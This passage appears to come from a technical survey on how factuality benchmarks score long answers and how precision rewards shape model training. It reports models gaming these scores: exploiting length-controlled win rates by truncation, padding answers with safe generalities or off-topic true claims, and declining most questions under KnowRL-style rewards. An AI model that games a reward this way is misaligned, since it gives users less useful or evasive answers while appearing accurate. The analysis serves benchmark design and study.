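Some of the omissions occurred because models failed to recognise the object in the photograph. When the questions named the object instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7. The remaining omissions may not be failures, since someone who asks their smart glasses about a pastry might not want an answer long enough to satisfy 15 checks.

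Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the first drafts of the questions and requirements, which people then revised over several rounds. Gemini models took the top two places. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge gave the same ranking of all 14 models, which is good evidence that the judge did not favour its own answers. The matching ranking doesn't show whether the requirements favour the kind of content that Gemini tends to include, and the results from *VeriFact* give some reason to worry that they do. Having a different company's model draft the requirements would test this.

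### What extra text costs

Adding text to an answer should never lower its coverage, weighted or not. Pasting the two biographies of Novak together would cover all ten facts and get a perfect score. For this reason, some older evaluations gave each answer a length allowance.

ICAT and *VeriFact* instead combine coverage with precision. Suppose Novak's short biography has 5 claims, all supported, and the long one has 40, of which 30 are supported. The harmonic mean of precision and weighted coverage is 0.77 for the short biography and 0.71 for the long one. But if all 40 claims were supported, the long biography would score higher than the short one, at 0.80, even though it doesn't mention her invention. Including precision penalizes false additions but not true ones that nobody needs.

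GAMUT doesn't penalize every false addition either. A statement lowers the score only if it contradicts one of the checks. Naming a dish outside the seven listed "neither helps nor hurts", and the rule makes no exception for a dish that doesn't contain the ingredient. A long answer could therefore contain many errors about things not on the list without lowering its score. Anyone using GAMUT to choose a model should measure precision separately.

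The strictest option is to count everything outside the list as an error. This is reasonable when the list is known exactly, as in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen et al., 2025). In the full version of its task, a model receives a set of claims and must write an answer that includes all of them and nothing else. The score is F1@K, where K is the number of claims in the prompt, so K doesn't have to be set using a median or a guess about what readers want.

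Two details of the scoring prevent a model from gaining by writing more. Coverage counts the distinct supplied claims that appear in the answer, so repeating one doesn't bring the model any closer to K. Any claim that doesn't match a supplied one lowers precision, even if it is true.

GPT-4o averaged 90.5 out of 100 across six kinds of writing task, but only 27.9% of its answers were perfect. PIC-LM, a small model that He and colleagues trained, did about as well, averaging 91.0 with 28.0% of its answers perfect. These results show that models have trouble controlling what they include even when they don't have to find or remember any facts.

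Even with an exact list, a program that pasted the supplied claims together would get a perfect score. He and colleagues therefore also had a language model rate how well the answers followed the original instructions, which serves the same purpose as an eligibility check. The pasted claims averaged 2.01 out of 5, compared with 3.92 for PIC-LM.

Checking answers against an exact list also measures how closely they follow the list, not whether they are true. One of the six tasks supplied false claims, for example by asking for a biography of Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a very low score because it consistently refused to write such biographies. Refusing is a failure if the user is writing fiction, but most people who want to know about Wilde would prefer it.

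No list of expected facts is complete, so counting every claim outside it as an error would be much too harsh for open questions. If 8 of the 40 claims in Novak's long biography match the list, precision would be 0.20 even if the other 32 were true. Some of those 32 might be trivial, but one might be that her filter ended a cholera outbreak, which the person who wrote the list didn't know. Ordinary coverage is less harsh, but it still gives no credit for that fact. Designers can reduce the problem by having people review a sample of supported claims that aren't on the list, then adding the useful ones and rescoring every model. This takes work, and the sample has to include claims from concise answers as well as long ones, or the additions will mostly be claims made by the most verbose models.

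## Correcting scores for length

Because neither precision nor coverage penalizes true but unnecessary statements, designers have tried to account for length in the score. They have given answers a length allowance, measured how much longer answers are than a reference answer, compared answers of similar length, and used regression to estimate how answers would score at equal length.

### A length allowance

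TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology organised by the US standards institute NIST, used an allowance for its definition questions, which ask for the main facts about a person, thing or organisation. Voorhees (2003), in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track*, describes an evaluation that scored these separately from questions with a single short answer. Suppose an answer has *l* characters, not counting spaces, and contains *r* of the *R* facts that assessors labelled vital and *a* of those they labelled okay:

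- coverage = *r*/*R*
- allowance = 100 × (*r* + *a*) characters
- length precision = 1 if *l* is within the allowance, otherwise allowance ÷ *l*
- score = (β² + 1) × length precision × coverage ÷ (β² × length precision + coverage)

TREC set β to 5 in 2003 and 3 in 2004, so coverage counted for much more than length.

On Novak's list, let the three most important facts (that she was a Slovak chemist, that she invented the filter, and that 40 countries used it) be vital and the other seven okay. With invented lengths, the scores are:

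| Answer | Vital facts | Okay facts | Characters | Allowance | Score, β = 5 | Score, β = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short biography | 3 | 1 | 350 | 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short biography plus filler | 3 | 1 | 2,000 | 400 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Long biography | 1 | 7 | 2,000 | 800 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both biographies together | 3 | 7 | 2,350 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The short biography now scores higher than the two pasted together. But the penalty is mild, since an answer five times as long as its allowance still scores 0.87 with the 2003 setting.

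TREC counted characters because assessors could agree on which basic facts belonged in an answer but had no good way to count everything else in it. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, calls length a "crude approximation" of that count, but good enough to correlate with people's opinions of the answers.

The allowance applies whether or not the extra text is true. A false sentence loses no points if it fits within the allowance, and no more than a true sentence of the same length if it doesn't. Each listed fact also adds the same 100 characters to the allowance, however much space it needs. "She had two brothers" takes about 20 characters, leaving 80 for filler, while a useful explanation of how the filter works might need 300.

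Adding trivia helps most when an answer is already too long. Once an answer exceeds its allowance, adding another okay fact raises its length precision if the fact takes fewer characters than 100 divided by the current length precision. For the biography with filler, that limit is 500 characters, even for a fact as minor as playing the cello.

TREC has since returned to lists of expected facts. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) uses them to evaluate systems that answer from retrieved documents. A designer who also brings back the length allowance should measure factual precision separately, which is much easier now that language models can check individual claims.

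### Excess over a reference answer

A length allowance depends on how many listed facts the answer contains. A simpler approach is to compare the answer's length with that of a reference answer.

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, do this for questions about British government services, such as benefits and taxes. A language model wrote the reference answers from pages on the official website, gov.uk. The benchmark splits each reference and each tested answer into claims and reports

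Δ*K* = claims in the model's answer − claims in the reference answer

The number of claims in the reference answer also serves as K in F1@K, so a question with a short reference answer has a low target.

All 11 models wrote more claims than the references contained. The average excess ranged from 5.4 claims for Gemini 3 Flash to 16.6 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Claude had the highest average F1@K, 0.87, despite writing the most excess claims.

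Majithia and colleagues then showed the models three example answers before each question. Six models wrote fewer claims, and five of those scored lower on F1@K. Four of the five models that wrote more claims scored higher. Some of the changes were tiny, and the examples may have affected more than length, but the results give little reason to treat every claim beyond the reference as useless.

It is also unclear what the extra claims were. An average F1@K of 0.87 requires an average precision of at least 77%, so by these averages, a typical Claude answer contained at least about 55 supported claims. The references average about 500 characters, which is far too short to contain that many. Claude must have repeated itself, or the checker must have accepted claims that weren't in the reference. Majithia and colleagues did see repetition in the longest answers, but their manual checks rarely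 found overlapping claims in the splitter's output, so a lenient checker may be part of the explanation.

Δ*K* only counts claims, so it cannot settle this. An answer can have the right number of claims and still be entirely wrong. Averaging can also hide errors in the count, since ten claims too many on one question and ten too few on another average to zero.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, avoid that cancellation in YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. People wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt, and the score is

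max(0, characters in the model's answer − characters in the shortest sufficient answer)

The shortest sufficient answer to "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" is "Jupiter". Other prompts ask for a single line of code, and some are too vague to answer, so the best reply to those is a brief request for clarification. The overall score is the average of the median excess length for each of the three kinds of prompt.

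Of 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest overall excess, 22.7 characters, compared with 86.8 for the much newer GPT-5.2. Rankings also depend on the kind of prompt. GPT-5 had the smallest median excess on factual questions, 8.5 characters, but didn't make the overall top ten.

YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, so "Saturn" would get a perfect score on the planet question, as would an empty reply. Borisov and colleagues consider the factual and coding prompts easy enough that nearly any model will get them right. That assumption is reasonable for comparing existing models but unsafe if developers start training on the score. The method is also hard to extend to biographies, because people would disagree about how short a sufficient biography can be. Borisov and colleagues revised or removed prompts that caused such disagreement.

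### Comparing answers of the same length

Matching lengths avoids having to decide how long an answer should be. Most work on this approach comes from preference judging, in which a judge compares a model's answer with a comparison model's. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the model's answer. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, calculates the win rate over 805 requests with GPT-4 as the judge. Longer answers tend to win on this benchmark.

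In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide an LLM judge's preference into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate from how unpredictable the text is given the request.

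In a test with GPT-4's own answers, copying an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and the repeated versions won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate from 50% to 65.8%, while asking for a concise one lowered it to 16.0%. The judge therefore seems to reward information more than length, and adjusting scores for length can remove credit for telling the reader more.

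Information mass is similar to level of detail, but it doesn't depend on truth. A surprising false claim can add as much information mass as a surprising true one, so benchmarks still need to check factual precision separately.

To match lengths, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to every request, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge then compared each answer with the reference in the same band. The win rate for concise answers rose from 16.0% to 28.4%, and the rate for detailed answers fell from 65.8% to 55.4%. Concise answers may still have been at a disadvantage, because a 30-word answer could be compared with a 190-word reference in the same band.

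The same method can test whether a model has improved or merely become wordier. Training the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, an open model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers lengthened its average answer from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and by 7.0 points against ones of matching length, so most of the improvement was not due to length.

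A factuality benchmark can ask every model for answers of 100 and 500 words, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and compare precision at each length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) supports stating a length because many requests leave the expected length unclear.

Matching has a drawback, because it removes the model's choice of length from the test. If a model writes 900 words when 50 would do, its answer is compared only with other 900-word answers, so it loses no points for verbosity. Hu and colleagues also warn that forcing an answer into a given length may change its meaning or quality.

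### Estimating the score at equal length

Regression can estimate the result of a matched comparison without new answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced this for preference judging. They model the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer as

logistic(*m* + φ tanh(*d*/*s*) + *q*)

Here *m* is the difference in quality between the two models, and *q* adjusts for the difficulty of the request. The difference in length between the two answers is *d*, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. Because the tanh function levels off, a very large difference in length affects the prediction only slightly more than a large one. After the formula is fitted, setting *d* to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities gives the length-controlled win rate.

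Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers as the comparison, so those answers had a win rate of 50% by definition. The same model's win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. Adjusting for length changed these rates to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

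The formula can still be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the comparison answers and about as long. Because the short answers lost and the answers of similar length won, the regression attributed the losses to length. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the adjusted figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

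Ordinary changes in length can also change the adjusted score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

A more basic problem is that the estimate needs both short and long answers from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If one model always writes 50 words and another always writes 500, there is no direct evidence of how either would do at the other's length, so the regression has to extrapolate.

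Hu and colleagues compared the regression's estimates with human preferences for three versions of GPT-4's answers. These are the win rates in percent:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, original lengths | Regression estimate | People, matched lengths | GPT-4 judge, matched lengths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

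The regression estimates what would happen at equal lengths, so it should be compared with people's preferences at matched lengths. Its average error is then 5.7 points. The paper's conclusion that the regression is unreliable relies on an unfair comparison with preferences at the original lengths, which gives an error of 16.4 points. But the judge's matched comparisons were closer, within about a point of the human ones, so generating new answers at a set length is worth the expense when a close ranking depends on it.

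### When adjustment reverses the result

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used regression to adjust faithfulness, which is factual precision with the retrieved passages as the source. They took 50 questions from three datasets and had GPT-5.1 answer each one under three instructions about length, using the same passages every time. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers:

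| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Faithfulness | Correlation of length and faithfulness | Adjusted faithfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer in one short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | −0.06 | 0.714 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.862 | −0.06 | 0.791 |
| Answer in detail with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | −0.46 | 0.824 |

The one-sentence answers scored 18 points higher than the detailed ones before adjustment for the logarithm of length, and 11 points lower after it. Levy and colleagues conclude that brevity fully explains the original lead, because shorter answers contain fewer claims to check.

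If every claim had the same chance of being supported, short and long answers would have the same expected faithfulness. Since the detailed answers had lower faithfulness, their claims must have been less well supported on average. A person reading them would see more unsupported claims, whatever the adjusted score.

The reversal also depends on a doubtful extrapolation. The published figures imply that the fitted line predicts a gap of about 29 points between one-sentence and detailed answers. The actual gap was 18, so the correction puts the detailed answers 11 points ahead. But length was clearly related to faithfulness only among the detailed answers. Applying one line to all 150 answers assumes that longer versions of the one-sentence answers would have been much less faithful, which the experiment couldn't test.

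The correlation between length and faithfulness also varied by dataset. It was −0.56 in SQuAD v2, where most questions call for a short phrase from a passage, and detailed answers there had an average faithfulness of only 0.539. It was −0.26 in MuSiQue and −0.25 in HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Both of these weaker correlations could be due to chance, and only ten questions came from HotpotQA. Levy and colleagues suggest that detailed answers to SQuAD questions depart most from the passages. If so, a single correction would be too small for SQuAD and too large for the others.

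The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the length of the answer. In a separate comparison, Levy and colleagues asked a model for longer answers and told it to cite a passage for each claim and to admit when the passages were insufficient. These answers were 16 to 18 points more faithful than one-sentence answers to the same questions.

### Whether to adjust at all

Whether to adjust a score for length depends on why the answers differ in length and how the score will be used. Two products might use the same model, but one tells it to write 100-word biographies and the other 500-word ones. If the model behaves like GPT-4o in Zhao and colleagues' test, the longer biographies will be about four points less precise. Someone comparing the underlying models should adjust for length, because the difference comes from an instruction, but someone choosing between the products should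 not, because customers will read the extra errors.

Adjusting for length is harder to justify when a model chooses how much to write. If writing more leads it to use facts it recalls less reliably, the adjustment discounts errors caused by that choice. Borisov and colleagues also cite evidence that models write more when they are uncertain. In that case, weak knowledge causes both the extra length and the errors, so adjusting for length removes some of the effect of weak knowledge from the score.

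A flat penalty for each word is worse than any of these corrections because it penalizes useful words as much as unnecessary ones. Suppose a 40-word answer explains how to take a medicine, and a 70-word answer also warns about a dangerous interaction with another drug. If both are fully accurate, the penalty ranks the answer without the warning higher. A length allowance based on listed facts could make room for the warning, as could a reference answer that includes it.

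These are reasonable choices for the main uses of a factuality score:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How reliable is the text that users receive? | Precision and detail level, without adjustment |
| Which model is more accurate when both write the same amount? | Precision at matched lengths |
| What do existing results suggest about accuracy at equal length? | Regression, if every model has both short and long answers |
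| Does a model say too much when a few words would do? | Excess over the shortest sufficient answer, with a correctness check |
| Does an answer give the important facts without much extra text? | Coverage with a length allowance, plus factual precision |

A benchmark that adjusts its scores for length should also publish the unadjusted scores and the answer lengths. If the adjustment changes which model comes first, the evaluator should ask both models for answers of the same length before trusting either ranking.

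## Training models on a precision score

Developers can also train a model to raise its precision score. The model can do this by leaving out false claims, which is what developers want, but also by giving very short answers or changing the subject.

### Training on pairs of answers

Training a model to be helpful tends to lengthen its answers and add errors. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to counter this in Llama 2 70B, a public model from Meta, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Given two answers to the same question, DPO makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. For each factual question, they had the model write several answers and paired the most precise with the least precise. They discarded pairs whose scores for following instructions differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

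Biographies changed as follows, with length compared to the model before DPO:

| Pairs used in DPO | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | – |
| Helpfulness | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | +22% |
| Precision | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | −5% |
| Both | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 | +14% |

Training on precision pairs removed an average of 1.3 supported claims and 2.9 unsupported ones from each biography. That is an improvement for anyone who minds an unsupported claim at least half as much as they value a supported one. Training on precision doesn't always shorten answers, though. On a set of general factual requests, the same training made answers 23% longer, while supported claims rose from 16.7 to 17.5 and unsupported ones fell from 29.0 to 19.0.

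The larger loss was in helpfulness. On AlpacaEval's general requests, the model trained only on precision pairs won 40.8% of comparisons with the one trained only on helpfulness pairs. Training on both kinds of pairs raised this to 51.7%. Amatya and colleagues repeated the full FLAME procedure, which also changes the training before DPO, and confirmed that it improved factuality. But their model won only 37.7% of its comparisons, while the published figure was 51.2%. The original scoring models were unreleased, so they had to use others, which may explain some of the gap.

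Some loss of detail is desirable. When Lin and colleagues asked for a biography of the little-known Marianne McAndrew, the model trained for helpfulness wrote a detailed answer with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. Both wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the better-known Ji Sung. An average claim count can't show whether a model has cut detail only where its knowledge is poor.

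### Pairing answers of similar length

Chen and colleagues explain how precision pairs can teach brevity. An answer that leaves out false statements is usually shorter, so the preferred answer in a pair tends to be the shorter one. DPO minimises

−log σ(β(*d*₁ − *d*₂))

where *d*₁ measures how much more likely training has made the preferred answer (as the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one), *d*₂ is the same for the rejected answer, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. Nothing in the formula identifies which claims were false. If the preferred answers are mostly shorter, a model can reduce the loss by writing less, which is probably easier than learning which of its facts are reliable.

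To address this, they paired only answers of similar length. They generated ten answers to each question and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision among pairs whose gap was above 0.1 and whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. For example, if three of the answers have 120, 300 and 310 words and precisions of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.70, the largest gap is between the first and the third, but the rule pairs the second with the third. They dropped questions with no qualifying pair, which left about 3,700 of some 4,000.

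The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model. Before DPO, they trained it to imitate the most precise of ten answers, regardless of length. Averaged over six sets of questions, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. DPO with matched pairs then raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7, but the win rate against the original model fell from 51.0% to 37.8%.

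Matching lengths removes one shortcut, but a model can still replace risky details with safe generalities of the same length. Chen and colleagues don't report a DPO run with unmatched pairs, so their results can't show how much the matching helped.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues' main experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training instead of learning from a fixed set of pairs. It wrote four answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. If *S* of an answer's *T* claims are supported (the paper writes *F* for *S*), the reward is

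*S*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*W*

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the last. In the third, *W* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep the answer relevant and helpful. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

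The weights make precision dominate the reward. When λ is 0.01, going from 10 to 50 supported claims adds only 0.015 to the reward. When μ is 0.1, winning the comparison adds 0.1, about as much as a ten-point rise in precision.

They trained a separate model for each combination of weights. These are averages over the six sets of questions, with precision and win rate in percent:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
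|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

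Rewarding both precision and detail gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. This model averaged 8.7 more claims and 8.3 more supported claims per answer than the precision-only model. These averages fit the finding, since a small model is unlikely to have had eight more specific facts to offer and to have got nearly all of them right.

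By these averages, the precision-and-detail model also beats the precision-and-relevance model on F1@K at every value of K. A benchmark that reported precision, detail level and F1@K would therefore rank the less relevant answers higher on all three, and the problem showed up only in the win rate.

Replacing the detail term with the relevance term lowered precision by 6.4 points and the number of supported claims by 9.3, but raised the win rate to 54.4%. Chen and colleagues use the resulting model as their main model. Its helpfulness advantage over the original came mostly from LongFact, where it won 65.2% of comparisons, and biographies, where it won 59.8%. Its win rate on the other four sets averaged about 50%. They had used LongFact questions as examples when generating the training questions, which may have contributed to the strong result there.

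The main model's win rate is much higher than the DPO model's 37.8%, but some of that gap may come from the relevance reward, which only the main model's reinforcement learning run used. The precision-only run allows a fairer comparison between reinforcement learning and DPO, and its model had a win rate of 43.5%.

Chen and colleagues relied on automatic judges for all these results because of the cost of having people check the answers. They used different models for training and testing. Llama-3.3-70B checked claims during training. In the final test, VeriScore's own models checked them, and GPT-4o replaced the original 8B model as the judge of helpfulness. This reduces the risk that the model merely learned the quirks of one checker. But training and testing both used VeriScore's method, which gives credit for any supported claim, even an irrelevant one.

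### True claims about something else

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. These facts may be informative to someone, unlike the obvious claims that Core removes, but they don't answer the question.

Amatya and colleagues found similar answers when they trained a model with this method. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67.

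These examples come from a run that left out the relevance term, but including it at its usual weight would hardly have changed their rank. A typical biography from that run had about 10 supported claims out of 26, which scores about 0.4, or 0.5 if the judge prefers it to the reference answer. The answer about garden designers scores almost twice as high even if the judge prefers the reference answer.

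It is less clear that training made the model change the subject more often. After training with the full reward, 36% of its biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, the lowest rate among the models that answered at length, which ranged up to 46%. On general factual requests, about 25% of its supported claims were irrelevant, compared with 20% for the original model. The relevance labels are also unreliable. Where two people agreed about a claim, they confirmed only 55% of the automatic "irrelevant" labels. The reward clearly gives credit for irrelevant claims, but this short run doesn't show that the model learned to exploit that.

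A model can also avoid errors by being vague. "Barack Obama was born in the United States" is as true as a sentence naming the hospital, and much harder to get wrong. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) addresses this for short questions by ranking the correct answers from most to least specific. An answer at level *j* earns 1/√*j*, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. If the hospital is level 1, Honolulu level 2 and the United States level 3, they earn 1, 0.71 and 0.58. A model that is certain of the country should name the hospital only if it is at least 79% sure of it. The method needs a ranked list of correct answers for every question, which would be hard to produce for a whole biography.

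### Why the precision-only model gave more detail

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers. However, the model they trained on precision alone gave 30.0 supported claims per answer, up from 23.5, and they don't explain why this result differs from their warning.

The first term of their reward may be part of the answer, because it isn't quite precision. As Amatya and colleagues point out, *S*/(*T* + 1) equals precision multiplied by *T*/(*T* + 1), which grows with the number of claims. An answer with one true claim scores 0.50 and an answer with ten true claims scores 0.91, although both have perfect precision. In the earlier example, a model has four possible claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. Expected precision is highest with only the first claim. With 1 added to the denominator, the expected reward is 0.495 for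 one claim, 0.647 for two, 0.710 for three and 0.708 for all four, so the best answer has three claims.

This may explain why the model didn't shrink its answers to one or two claims, but the effect is too weak to explain the gain in detail. Before reinforcement learning, the model's answers had roughly 31 claims. Going from 31 to 40 at the same precision raises the term by less than 1%.

A second explanation is that the model may have added safe general statements. When a model gets 56% of its claims right, almost any such statement is more likely to be true than its average claim, so adding them raises both precision and detail level. The precision-only model's low win rate is consistent with this. But the model trained with the relevance term gave almost as much detail (29.0 supported claims), and the judge preferred its answers to the original model's. It may have become better at choosing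 which facts to state, since it was also learning to reason before answering.

The result also partly fits the warning, since the precision-only model made about 40 claims per answer, down from about 46. But most of what it dropped was unsupported. A training run with plain *S*/*T* would show how much the added 1 matters.

Li and colleagues also found that a precision reward can reduce coverage. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with FActScore as the reward and tested it on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Precision rose from 0.532 to 0.647, while coverage, measured against a target of 32 supported claims, fell from 0.503 to 0.472. On LongFact, the trained model won only 29.6% of comparisons with the original model. Adding a term for the number of claims to the reward raised coverage on LongWiki to 0.616, with precision at 0.568, and raised the win rate on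 LongFact to 70.3%.

In another of their experiments, a reward based only on how likely each claim was to be true raised precision on LongWiki from 0.435 to 0.724 but cut coverage from 0.661 to 0.369. On LongFact, coverage rose slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633. The effect of a precision reward on detail seems to depend on the questions as well as the reward formula.

### Rewarding only fully accurate answers

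*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward for long answers. An answer scores 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. It loses 0.2 for faults such as garbled text, and up to 0.2 for giving too little information. This second penalty is the full 0.2 for a sufficient answer with no extra detail and zero for a comprehensive one.

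The penalty for thin answers is too small to offset the risk that a longer answer contains even one error, unless the model is extremely accurate. Suppose each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A bare answer with 5 claims has an expected reward of 0.98⁵ − 0.2, or 0.70, while a comprehensive answer with 20 claims has an expected reward of 0.98²⁰, or 0.67. The comprehensive answer has the higher expected reward only when accuracy is above about 98.4%, or so low that even the bare answer will probably contain an error.

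Wang and colleagues saw the model become evasive, avoiding errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, a small public model. In one version, the reward checked only the final answer, and in the other it also checked the model's summary of its own reasoning. The last two columns come from multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were supported:

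| Questions and version | Fully accurate answers | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biographies, original | 5.0% | 16.6 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Biographies, answer checked | 44.0% | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Biographies, summary checked too | 44.2% | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact, original | 38.0% | 22.6 | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact, answer checked | 74.7% | 11.2 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| LongFact, summary checked too | 73.0% | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.4 |

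The biographies improved for most readers, because the original model had made up most of what it wrote. On LongFact, however, the version that checked only the answer made 9.5 fewer supported claims and 1.9 fewer unsupported ones, which is an improvement only for readers who mind an error at least about five times as much as they value a correct claim. For the other version, the threshold is about three times.

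The share of fully accurate answers also overstates the improvement in biographies, because Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as accurate. They report that the trained Qwen models declined about 30% of the biography requests.

They tried two other rewards to restore detail:

- **Informative win rate.** A judge compared the answer with one from the original model and gave a reward of 1 if the new answer was more informative, regardless of accuracy. This barely changed the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original model's long ones contained so many errors, even though it was supposed to ignore accuracy.
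- **Claim ratio.** The model earned the number of claims in its answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, up to 1. Answers became longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the three methods on all the long-form tests.

Neither settled the trade-off between accuracy and detail, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on which an application needs more. The claim ratio counts unsupported claims, which may explain its poor accuracy. An answer with one error has already lost the whole reward for accuracy, so adding more invented claims raises the ratio without further penalty. Counting only supported claims would remove that incentive, though it would still reward irrelevant ones. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding coverage of a rubric produced wordier answers with more unnecessary and incorrect content.

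An all-or-nothing reward doesn't always reduce detail. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction with web documents, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's main comparison for long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. A reward based on VeriScore lowered the share of incorrect claims to 51.7% but cut the model's AlpacaEval score by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward.

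Several differences from Wang and colleagues' method could explain why this model kept its detail, though no experiment has separated their effects. The checker used in its training penalised only contradictions, so it didn't penalise true but obscure claims that the documents didn't mention. Training also penalised drift from the original model, a penalty Wang and colleagues had removed, and stopped early if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

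Rewards for short answers can lead a model to refuse questions. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of 3*p* − 1, so declining is better whenever *p* is below two thirds. In four of their five training runs, the model ended up declining about 97% of questions or more. This did not happen in the fifth run, which followed the published recipe most closely.

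The released KnowRL model declined to answer 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2% for the model it was trained from. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Later tests and alternatives

Amatya and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' method and did not reproduce the large gains. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual requests, while the number of supported claims fell by about 10% on both. They ran only about a tenth of the published training and trained only a small set of added parameters, so their result is weak evidence against the full method. The loss of detail came mainly from the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate the most precise answers. This stage had also reduced detail in the original experiment.

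The result also depended on the evidence used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues used web search, the trained model's biographies were slightly less precise than the original model's. When they checked the same claims against Wikipedia, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote full answers, and the trained model scored higher than the original.

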